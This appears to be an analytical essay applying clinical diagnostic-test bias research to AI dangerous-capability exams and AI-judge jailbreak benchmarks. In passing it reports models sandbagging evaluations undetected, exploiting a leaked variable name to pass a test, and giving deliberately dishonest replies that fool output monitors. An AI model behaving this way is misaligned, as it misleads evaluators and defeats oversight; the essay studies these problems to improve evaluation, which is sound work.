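In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of medical tests. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of their criteria. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses that the earlier team had not used. Only one study had no design deficiency. The table gives relative diagnostic odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

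| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control recruitment | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) for severe cases and healthy controls; 1.1 (0.4–3.4) for other case-control designs |
| Different reference standards for different participants | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Lack of blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Non-consecutive recruitment | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
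| Partial verification | No consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

The intervals from Rutjes and colleagues are wider, even though their newer study is more than twice as large, because they let a flaw's effect vary from test to test. This is more realistic than the assumption by Lijmer and colleagues that a flaw affects every test equally, but it leaves more uncertainty.

Case-control recruitment has the largest estimate in both studies, but the figure of 4.9 comes from only five studies of two tests. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for infection with a particular class of bacteria, and much smaller for the CAGE questionnaire for alcohol problems. So readers can't correct a published accuracy figure by dividing it by three. The low estimate for the other case-control designs suggests that the bias comes mainly from choosing extreme cases and very healthy controls, and less from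 recruiting two separate groups, though the interval is too wide to be sure. A study that tries a deception test on deliberately corrupted models and ordinary ones could have this extreme design.

Using different reference standards also inflates accuracy in both studies, although the newer study's interval includes 1. Reitsma and colleagues give the example of D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the lung. Doctors may send patients with a positive D-dimer for a CT scan and wait to see what happens to the rest, so they may never find some of the clots the test missed.

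The small effect of blinding is an average over tests that a machine can score and tests that depend on someone's judgement. The true effect may well be larger than 1.1 or 1.3 for the tests that depend on judgement.

Rutjes and colleagues also found that collecting data retrospectively raised measured accuracy (1.6, interval 1.1 to 2.2). Flaws in a study can also make a test look less accurate than it is. In studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the diagnostic odds ratio was half as high (0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9) as in studies that selected patients by symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors treat the obvious cases without testing and never test the very unlikely ones, which leaves the patients who are difficult to diagnose.

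In the same analysis, random sampling, which QUADAS-2 accepts as sound, unexpectedly came out worse than non-consecutive recruitment, at 1.7 (0.9 to 3.2). Only 17 studies used random sampling, so this is probably noise, and the estimates for the other small groups may also be unreliable.

### What silence in a report means

Lijmer and colleagues found that studies overestimated accuracy when they did not describe the participants (1.4, interval 1.1 to 1.7) or gave no criteria for the test (1.7, interval 1.1 to 2.5). If that held generally, a reader could treat every gap in a report as a sign of inflated results.

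The later study does not support such a rule. When researchers did not report how they sampled patients, whether they blinded the readers or how they set the cut-off, the relative ratio was 0.9 in each case, with an interval that included 1. Missing details are therefore weak evidence that a study's result is too high, which supports the QUADAS practice of rating such a study "unclear" instead of "high risk".

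### Thresholds chosen afterwards

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) used simulations, where the true accuracy is known, to measure the bias that arises when researchers pick the best-looking cut-off from their own data. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 participants reported about 90% for both, and studies of 200 participants reported about 86%.

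The chosen cut-off can itself be badly wrong. Vega-Dienstmaier (2021), in *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs*, describes a similar experiment with a screening questionnaire for depression after childbirth. The researchers drew random samples of several sizes from a database of 13,255 people, 1,000 samples per size, and chose the best cut-off in each. The "optimal" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people, and still ranged from 6 to 16 in samples of 200.

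Rutjes and colleagues looked for the same bias in published studies and found a relative ratio of 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.9, which is inconclusive on its own. But the estimate is about what one would expect from fairly large studies, since the simulated figures convert to relative ratios of about 2.9 for 40 participants and 1.4 for 200. These ratios were calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in either paper.

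Sample size matters in model evaluations too. If each model counts as one participant, an accuracy study of 20 models is smaller than anything Leeflang and colleagues report in their summary. A cut-off chosen after seeing the data would therefore deserve more suspicion in such a study than in a hospital study with hundreds of patients.

### Biases that the averages hide or miss

Partial verification seems harmless in the table above, even though dropping the uncultured samples in the dipstick example badly distorted both sensitivity and specificity. The diagnostic odds ratio of that distorted table is still 36, or (240 × 63) ÷ (70 × 6), because the rise in sensitivity cancels the fall in specificity. If the researchers instead count the uncultured samples as free of infection, the ratio rises to 391.

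Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure. The weakness explains why a review that looked at sensitivity and specificity separately could reach a different conclusion. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) covers research published up to October 2011 and reports consistent evidence that accuracy is affected by partial verification, case-control design, the choice of reference standard, differing reference standards and variation between observers. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity, which is a problem for anyone who uses a test to rule out danger.

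The effect of excluding participants is harder to measure. Rutjes and colleagues tried to do so for dropouts and uninterpretable results, but gave up because fewer than half of the 487 studies reported either. An earlier survey, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004), had also found no evidence on dropouts, arbitrary thresholds or incorporation bias.

The items in QUADAS-2 thus have quite unequal support:

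| Concern | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Case-control recruitment, differing reference standards | Direct measurement in many studies, though the size of the effect varies between tests |
| Blinding, consecutive recruitment | Direct measurement, with small or conflicting effects |
| Threshold chosen afterwards | Mainly simulation |
| Partial verification | Evidence of changes in sensitivity and specificity, which the odds ratio can hide |
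| Incorporation bias, unsuitable interval between tests | Mainly reasoning; the measured effects are 1.4 (0.7–2.8) and 1.1 (0.7–1.6) |
| Excluded participants | Reasoning and worked examples |

The sorting is an interpretation of these studies, but Reitsma and colleagues make the general point that the case for bias rests on examples or theory for many aspects of method. The items are still worth keeping, because the arithmetic of a two-by-two table is enough to prove that excluding the wrong people can ruin a result. But relying on examples and theory does mean that an AI evaluator who wants to know how much omitting failed runs changes a score won't find a typical figure in medicine.

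### The same flaws in studies of diagnostic AI

Medical AI has not escaped these problems. Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, collected 50 systematic reviews of AI systems that diagnose disease (their results section counts 48). In 36 of the reviews, the reviewers had appraised the quality of the studies, and in 27 they had used QUADAS-2. Those 27 reviews supplied ratings for 423 studies:

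| QUADAS-2 domain | Studies at high or unclear risk of bias |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | 243 (57.5%) |
| Index test | 110 (26%) |
| Reference standard | 121 (28.6%) |
| Flow and timing | 157 (37.1%) |

Adding "high" to "unclear" combines studies in which reviewers could see a flaw with studies whose reports gave too little information to judge. For patient selection, reviewers rated 113 studies high risk and the other 130 unclear. For flow and timing, Jayakumar and colleagues put only 37 of the 157 at high risk, so most of the concern there is about missing information.

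In a review of AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, 32 of 33 studies were at high risk of bias because their reference standard was a human reading of the X-ray, with no sputum culture. Such a study can show that the software agrees with radiologists, but not that either is right. Jayakumar and colleagues also warn that leaving out blurred images, or testing on images that overlap with the training set, can make a system look more accurate than it would be in a clinic.

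Reviewers often found the standard tool a poor fit. Eight of the review teams modified an existing quality tool to suit AI studies, and Jayakumar and colleagues called for a dedicated version of QUADAS. Adapting the questions to frontier models would continue this practice and carry the same risk that each team ends up with its own tool.

### Whether two reviewers give the same rating

A risk-of-bias tool is a measuring instrument. If two competent reviewers use it on the same study and reach different ratings, the rating depends as much on the reviewer as on the study.

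Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between reviewers. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. *Evaluation of QUADAS, a tool for the quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy* describes a test in which three reviewers independently used the original QUADAS to rate 30 studies on peripheral arterial disease. Kappa was 0.66 over all items, 0.73 for whether the patients were representative, and 0.55 for whether the report clearly described the selection criteria. The reviewers skipped the question about the quality of the reference standard because their review included only studies with a specified one. That question would often be the most contentious one for safety evaluations.

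Reviewers agreed much less in other studies. When two reviewers rated 50 randomly chosen physical therapy studies, only 14% of the QUADAS-2 items reached a kappa above 0.40, a level many researchers call moderate agreement. For the original QUADAS, the share was 7%.

The evidence is mixed on how well raters agree when they use PROBAST, the risk-of-bias tool for prediction models. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* reports low agreement. But 27 pairs of assessors who rated 760 COVID-19 prediction models agreed well even before they met to settle their differences. Their agreement on the overall risk of bias was 0.82 for model development and 0.78 for validation.

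Part of the conflict may come from the statistics. The COVID-19 figures use a form of kappa adjusted for lopsided ratings. Ordinary kappa can be very low when nearly every study gets the same rating, as a check of STARD's own items shows. Assessors went through 32 papers twice, and the two rounds matched 88% of the time on whether a paper stated its aims. Kappa for that item was only 0.30, because nearly all the papers stated their aims and chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. The rounds matched less often, 78% of the time, on whether a paper described the study population, but kappa was 0.57.

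Neither statistic is enough without the raw percentages. If almost every prediction model is at high risk of bias, two reviewers can agree on the overall verdict for different reasons, and their advice to a developer trying to fix the problem would conflict. Reitsma and colleagues recommend that reviewers test their form on at least five varied reports and discuss every discrepancy before rating the rest.

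*Piloting QUADAS-3*, by Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, describes four stages of usability testing. The steering group tried the tool on five papers, 16 people used it in a workshop, seven researchers thought aloud while working through it, and another seven applied it in five actual reviews. Most of the feedback was positive. Users liked rating individual estimates and defining an ideal trial, but they also asked for clearer wording and worked examples. Such feedback can remove misunderstandings, which should help reviewers agree, but it would take separate measurements to find out whether they agree more often than they did with QUADAS-2.

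### Better reports, better studies

Studies of test accuracy were poorly reported before STARD. Rutjes and colleagues examined 487 studies from reviews published by April 2002, the year before the guideline first appeared. Most of the reports (87%) defined positive and negative results, but only 41% gave the number of people who had read the index test, and only 17% included confidence intervals or standard errors for accuracy.

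Reitsma and colleagues see signs that reporting has improved since 2003, citing a 2015 paper by Korevaar and colleagues, *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies: some improvements after 10 years of STARD*. Journals and research training were also changing over that period, so comparisons over time can't show how much of the improvement the STARD guideline caused.

Better reporting does not make a study less biased. If every diagnostic AI study in the review by Jayakumar and colleagues had fully described its patient selection, the 130 "unclear" ratings would have become "low" or "high", and readers would have known which studies to discount. The number of badly designed studies would have been the same. Guidelines could plausibly improve design indirectly, since researchers may plan more carefully when they know they must disclose their choices, but the available evidence for this is discouraging.

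That evidence comes from the same survey of prediction research that found low agreement on PROBAST. It covers 139 systematic reviews, of which 85 rated 2,477 studies by domain and 54 answered individual questions for 2,458 studies. High risk of bias was common, especially in the analysis, and stayed roughly level over time even as important publications on methods appeared. The researchers compared the trends with citations of those publications only by eye, which is a crude test for an effect. Later reviewers may also have applied stricter standards, which would hide some real progress, but a large improvement would probably still have been visible.

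Assessing the quality of studies has become common much faster than the studies themselves have improved. A survey two years after QUADAS appeared in 2003 found that about half of 114 reviews had assessed the quality of their studies, using 91 different tools between them. Ochodo, van Enst and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating quality assessments of primary studies in the conclusions of diagnostic accuracy*, looked at 65 reviews from 2012 and found that 60 had assessed study quality, usually with QUADAS.

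Reviewers discussed the quality ratings in 47 of the reviews, but took them into account in their conclusions about the test in only six. Eight teams found that study quality had a significant effect on their pooled results, but none mentioned this in their conclusions. Ochodo and colleagues partly blame the handbooks, which tell reviewers to consider quality but barely explain how.

One of the six exceptions was a review of biopsies for precancerous changes of the cervix. The pooled sensitivity was high, but most of the studies had checked the biopsy result against further tissue mainly in women whose biopsy was positive. The reviewers therefore wrote in their conclusion that the high sensitivity was probably spurious.

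## Question sets that test for dangerous knowledge

Many tests of dangerous ability are written exams. A developer asks a model dozens or hundreds of questions about virology, chemistry or computer security, marks the answers against a key, and compares the score with a threshold, often based on how human experts scored on the same exam. The test is meant to rule out danger. Suppose a novice who wants to make a biological weapon mainly needs someone to explain why a laboratory procedure failed. If the model is worse at this than a working virologist, it probably can't give the novice that help.

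*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes performance below the expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A score above the threshold is much less conclusive, since a model could outscore virologists on a written test and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

The inference fails if the threshold is in the wrong place, if the developer has altered the exam, or if better prompting would have raised the score. QUADAS-2 covers these problems mostly in its index-test domain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address them directly by asking developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, how they elicited the answers, how experts performed, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusion wrong. None of the developers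 or reviewers discussed below used the clinical tools, so applying these tools to their exams is an extrapolation.

### The Virology Capabilities Test in 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Virologists wrote its 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. In the version SecureBio recommends, a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

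OpenAI used an early variant of the test in its April 2025 report on o3, a model trained to reason before answering. It chose a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio then published its recommended version and tested both models on it. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

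Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling. It is also a weaker test of what a model knows. On a question with five statements, a model guessing blindly would pick the single right answer one time in five, but would mark all five statements correctly only one time in 32. A model that recognises one true statement but can't judge the other four gets full credit in the first format and usually none in the second. If both models answered all 322 questions, the gap of nine points is more than chance would normally produce (the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 points). The early variant had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

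OpenAI had disclosed the single-answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format. But OpenAI did not warn in the o3 report that this choice could hide a difference between models. In the same report, it did explain a similar change to another exam, replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for the virology test, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports that spring, but it compared the model only with other Gemini models. Readers could tell that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than its predecessors, but not whether it was better than a virologist. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the six chemical and biological tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

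They acknowledge that their comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts took the harder format and Gemini took the easier one. Reviewers also disagree about what the Gemini report contained. In a November 2025 table, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute credited the report with human and expert baselines, perhaps because the institute used a later version or counted something else as a baseline.

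### Thresholds and the experts behind them

QUADAS includes a question about whether the threshold was set in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results can inflate accuracy figures. A developer with one new model and no reference standard has no accuracy figure, but it could still set the threshold just above the model's score after seeing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes four exams for its "High" level of biological and chemical ability, at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. One is the virology test, now in the format that SecureBio prefers. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can correct errors that the exam's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that are not available online. The tacit-knowledge exam covers knowledge that people usually gain through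 lab work or from colleagues.

| Exam | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Number not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of these "indicative thresholds" are set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. The fourth is a group score, which OpenAI calculated by using the experts' most common answer to each question as the panel's answer. Using one rule for several exams leaves less room to adjust the thresholds than choosing each one separately.

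The samples of experts are small, though. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third-best score. There is also a 7% chance that all 12 fall below the true 80th percentile of such experts, which would make the threshold too low and cause a false alarm. A threshold that was too high would be worse, because a model that outperforms most experts could fall below it and be cleared.

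Companies can also set different thresholds for the same test. Anthropic considers a score on the virology test notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, whereas OpenAI uses 31%. A score of 27% would therefore be notable to Anthropic but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

The thresholds are less certain at OpenAI's "Critical" level, which covers help to experts with novel threats. In the four tests at that level, the model has to predict laboratory measurements. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data, and OpenAI writes of each that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more. It doesn't report whether it chose them before seeing Astra's results, so a QUADAS reviewer would have to mark this "unclear".

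This may not matter much on the new tests, because Astra scored well below the thresholds. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test that asks how mutations change the function of a human protein.

Astra came closer to the threshold on the older fourth test, which concerns the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. Anthropic has a related test from the same supplier and counts a model as notable if it beats ESM-2. Astra would easily have passed a threshold of that kind. The tests differ in other ways, including how much data the model receives, but the choice of threshold clearly makes a large difference to the result.

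Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, has a good example of keeping a threshold fixed. In a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic had found new metrics that separated recent models better than the old metrics did. It reported the new metrics but applied its benchmarks to the old ones, for consistency with earlier cards and because the human participants had worked towards the old metrics.

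### Effort behind a low score

Elicitation is part of the index test because it can greatly change a model's score. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of reasoning puzzles with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard version. The puzzles don't test knowledge of weapons, but whether the model reached an 80% threshold would have depended on which software was used.

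A low score can reflect a lack of ability, weak elicitation, or safeguards that held the model back, and McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell which. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software where they seemed relevant, and describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". This caveat is right, but it weakens the argument for ruling out danger, because a model that scores below the threshold may still be capable of exceeding it. The developer also needs some reason to think that a determined attacker could not get the model above the threshold.

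*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted in September 2026, raises this problem about the RNA task. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The review estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. This estimate is loose, because the review's own prices, $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a researcher, give a ratio of 6 to 15 before any charge for computer hardware. Mythos 5.1 had already beaten the 75th percentile of the 57 participants, and a bigger budget would not have changed that, but it might have raised the model's average above the best human's score, which was Anthropic's second benchmark.

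Refusals also lower scores, so OpenAI publishes a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On the tacit-knowledge exam, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. The difference implies that Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, and that method would give 86% here. A developer that published only the raw score would have reported a result well below the threshold.

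The same correction weakens the one reassuring result in the table. Astra's ProtocolQA score rises to 45.4%, still below the threshold of 54%. But with only 108 questions, a rough 95% interval around that score runs from 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. Averaging over several runs would narrow the interval a little. Astra may well be below the 80th-percentile expert on this exam, but the evidence for that is weaker than it appears from comparing the two percentages alone.

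Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards. This deals with refusals more directly, but it changes which model they are testing. Removing refusals also doesn't always raise the score. On OpenAI's protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40.

A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations without getting caught, and it succeeded. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, reports that the successor model's scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. He worries about deliberate underperformance, but a small drop is weak evidence of it, since refusals or ordinary variation between runs could also cause one.

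### Which questions, and who has seen them

Reviewers using QUADAS check whether a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients. The nearest equivalent for an exam would be a random sample of everything an attacker needs to know, but nobody has a complete list to sample from. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions cover five stages of making a biological threat, so the exam at least doesn't skip a stage. TroubleshootingBench is built from protocols that the experts who wrote it happened to have used themselves. In either case, an average score hides gaps. An attack fails if one essential step fails, so a model that gets 60% on every stage poses a different problem from one that gets 75% on four stages and zero on the fifth, although both average 60%. Scores by stage would help, though developers may have security reasons for withholding them.

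Exclusions can be harder to see than in a clinical study. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI tested Grok 4 on only the text questions from the virology test, so the result doesn't measure how the model handles laboratory images. OpenAI concentrates on biology because the potential harm is greater, and it also uses those results as indicators for chemical weapons. Its chemistry rating is therefore based largely on tests that include no chemical threats. A reviewer would raise a concern about applicability, however good the biology tests were.

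Private question sets are even harder to judge. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a test of 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

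Secrecy does keep an exam from leaking into a model's training data, where it could inflate the model's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber security test of whether models can exploit known flaws in a piece of browser software, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

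An answer can also leak during the test. In one biology exam, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that exactly one would, from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and is retiring the exam.

Leaked answers usually raise scores. They are less harmful than weak elicitation when a developer is trying to rule out danger, because they tend to cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. But they still make comparisons between models unreliable, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers.

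### From a written answer to a working experiment

OpenAI chose troubleshooting questions because it thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, but the exams don't test this hypothesis about the threat. The questions also start further along than a novice would, because an expert has already noticed what went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice working alone in a laboratory may not know that anything has failed.

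The expert baseline has a related weakness because it compares a model working alone with a virologist working alone, while the safety claim concerns a novice working with the model. Anthropic found that, among the specialists and non-specialists who tried Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its mistakes, while the others tended to carry them forward. A model that beats most experts on an exam could therefore help an expert more than a novice. The exam could also understate how much the model helps a novice, because a novice can ask follow-up questions and an exam usually allows one answer. Trials with human participants test the safety claim more directly.

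### One exam in two reports

The virology test appears in both September 2026 system cards, so readers can compare how the two developers handled it. The judgements in this table are a descriptive appraisal based on the clinical items, not a QUADAS rating.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance? | Probably. The expert scores are older than the model, but there is no date for the choice of percentile. | Probably. The exam and the expert average are both older than the model. |
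| Run as its makers intended? | Yes, in SecureBio's preferred format | In Anthropic's own updated implementation |
| Expert baseline | 36 virologists, average 22.1%, threshold near the 80th percentile | Average of 22.1% used as the threshold |
| Elicitation | Various methods, with a second score for refusals | Partly on an earlier helpful-only version |
| Score | 55.8% (63.1% with refusals counted as correct) | 58% |
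| Company's conclusion from all its tests | "High", as a precaution | May be able to help with known weapons |

Anthropic rewrote its version of the exam so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic regards the differences as unimportant, and it is right when the scores are compared with a threshold of 22.1%, because all four are well above it. But the differences would matter to anyone using the exam to decide which model is more capable, because the two versions rank the models in opposite orders.

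Anthropic is less clear about which model it tested. It writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but later explains that several scores in the exams on known weapons come from the earlier helpful-only version, because the final one tended to refuse. The second account is more detailed and presumably correct, but a reader can't tell which version scored the 58%.

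These uncertainties don't affect either company's conclusion, because both models scored so far above the experts that no reasonable choice of threshold or refusal rule would put them below the threshold. The careful handling of thresholds and baselines comes at a time when the exam can no longer rule out danger.

### When a test can no longer rule danger out

Developers first respond by assuming that the model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" because it scored above the threshold on three of the four exams when refusals were counted as correct, though OpenAI says laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion. Anthropic similarly treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. Once a company has made this assumption, a higher score on the same exam doesn't change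 how it treats the model.

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge exam and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher. It has already retired two older cyber tests for that reason. A biology test that it is dropping had a worse problem, because it scored the model's DNA designs using another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory results. OpenAI feared that a better score might come from copying that model's mistakes. Similarly, when a dipstick and a culture are wrong about the same samples, their agreement makes both look accurate. The new tests for the Critical level use laboratory measurements instead of predictions.

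For the most serious threats, companies increasingly rely on overall judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that build on its early-warning tests. Anthropic has two automated tests for novel weapons, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one benchmark of notable capability on each. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists that developing such weapons would require, because experts who worked with it found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch. It calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for this decision. In June, Anthropic had described the same decision about Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models.

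That may be the right way to weigh the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the conclusion, but objects that it may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this risk. Of the three chemists among them, two rated the model's help 3 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it 0.

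The threshold problem recurs here in a form that is harder to check. Mowshowitz reviews the next card, for Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it. A decision that relies on judgement can still include advance commitments. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. It could state before the next round how many such ratings, from how many experts, would change its decision.

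## Harmful-request tests scored by an AI judge

Harmful-request tests measure how often a model gives harmful help. A reply to someone who asks how to poison a neighbour can't be marked against an answer key, as a virology exam can, so evaluators need a judgement on each reply. One test can produce tens of thousands of replies, so they usually give this job to an AI judge and report its verdicts as a refusal rate or a rate of harmful replies. Many of these tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work.

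*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworded with 11 jailbreak techniques. The judge is a group of models that works in stages. It checks whether the reply is a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for practical help with it. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. Violations made up 11.1% of replies to the original requests and 18.7% of replies to the reworded ones.

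In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) find that published claims such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" typically come without the prompts, the instructions to human raters or the reason for the threshold.

The QUADAS questions about reference standards apply almost unchanged when the AI judge is the index test and human labels are the reference standard. None of the studies below used QUADAS, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

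### The human labels behind a judge

A judge's measured error rates are only as reliable as the human labels they are based on. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled replies. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of them and agreed well on whether a reply was a violation (0.88), but less well on the two underlying scores (0.54 and 0.63). Each of the other 819 replies was then labelled by just one reviewer, so the agreement figures come from less than 5% of the set. *AILuminate*, the consortium's general safety benchmark, instead collected three labels for every reply used to tune its judge and took the majority.

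The 859 replies also came from 15 requests, or about 57 replies per request. If the judge's handling of replies to the same request had a correlation of 0.1, the set would provide about as much information as 130 independent replies. Maple and colleagues used the same labels to choose between candidate judges, which is similar to choosing a cut-off after seeing the results, so the chosen judge will probably do somewhat worse on new replies.

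*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against 600 replies labelled by the research team. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. The judge matched the human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

A clinical reviewer would have two concerns about this check. First, the team re-examined only the replies on which the judge and the human disagreed, without showing the relabellers the earlier verdicts. With a yes-or-no label, this procedure can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, and it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge and the human shared. Second, for the two models that were easiest to jailbreak, the team sampled equal numbers of replies that the judge had flagged and replies it had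 passed. If the judge passed most replies in the full test, this sample makes its miss rate look too low. This is the partial verification problem from the dipstick study, and the remedy is again to weight each group by its size in the full test.

The miss rate matters because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as "universal" in a subject area only if the judge scores it as successful on at least 75% of the requests. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get that score. Some jailbreaks did get it, so the judge presumably misses fewer of the replies from the strongest jailbreaks. But a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests could easily score below 75%, which would make the model look more secure than it is.

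Human labels can also be wrong in the same way as the judge. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that some models answer harmful requests with replies that look harmful but are deliberately dishonest. These replies misled every output-only monitor tested, although simple detectors reading the models' internal activity could identify them reliably. A person without expert knowledge might be misled too. The labellers in the study by Timm and colleagues were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology, and they judged whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. Shared errors like this make the judge look more accurate than it is, and they make the attack success rate too high as a measure of real help.

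### Swapping the judge

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reported rate depends on the choice of judge. They had three models each hold 120 conversations designed to tempt the model into deceiving a simulated user, then had the same three models judge all the conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations judged free of violations.

| Judge | Conversations by GPT-5.5 | Conversations by Opus 4.7 | Conversations by Grok 4.3 |
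|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first with one judge and last with another. These differences between judges are much larger than the chance variation between runs. When GPT-5.5 judged its own 120 conversations five more times, it flagged between 81% and 83% of them each time. With new conversations generated from the same scenarios, it flagged between 82% and 87%. Changing how much evidence the judge needed before flagging a conversation moved the share flagged from about 80% to over 90%.

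The close match between the scores that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave to GPT-5.5's conversations, 82% and 80%, is misleading because the two judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. Kappa is about 0.30. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user's pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual lapses. The comparison has no human reference standard, so it can't show which judge was right.

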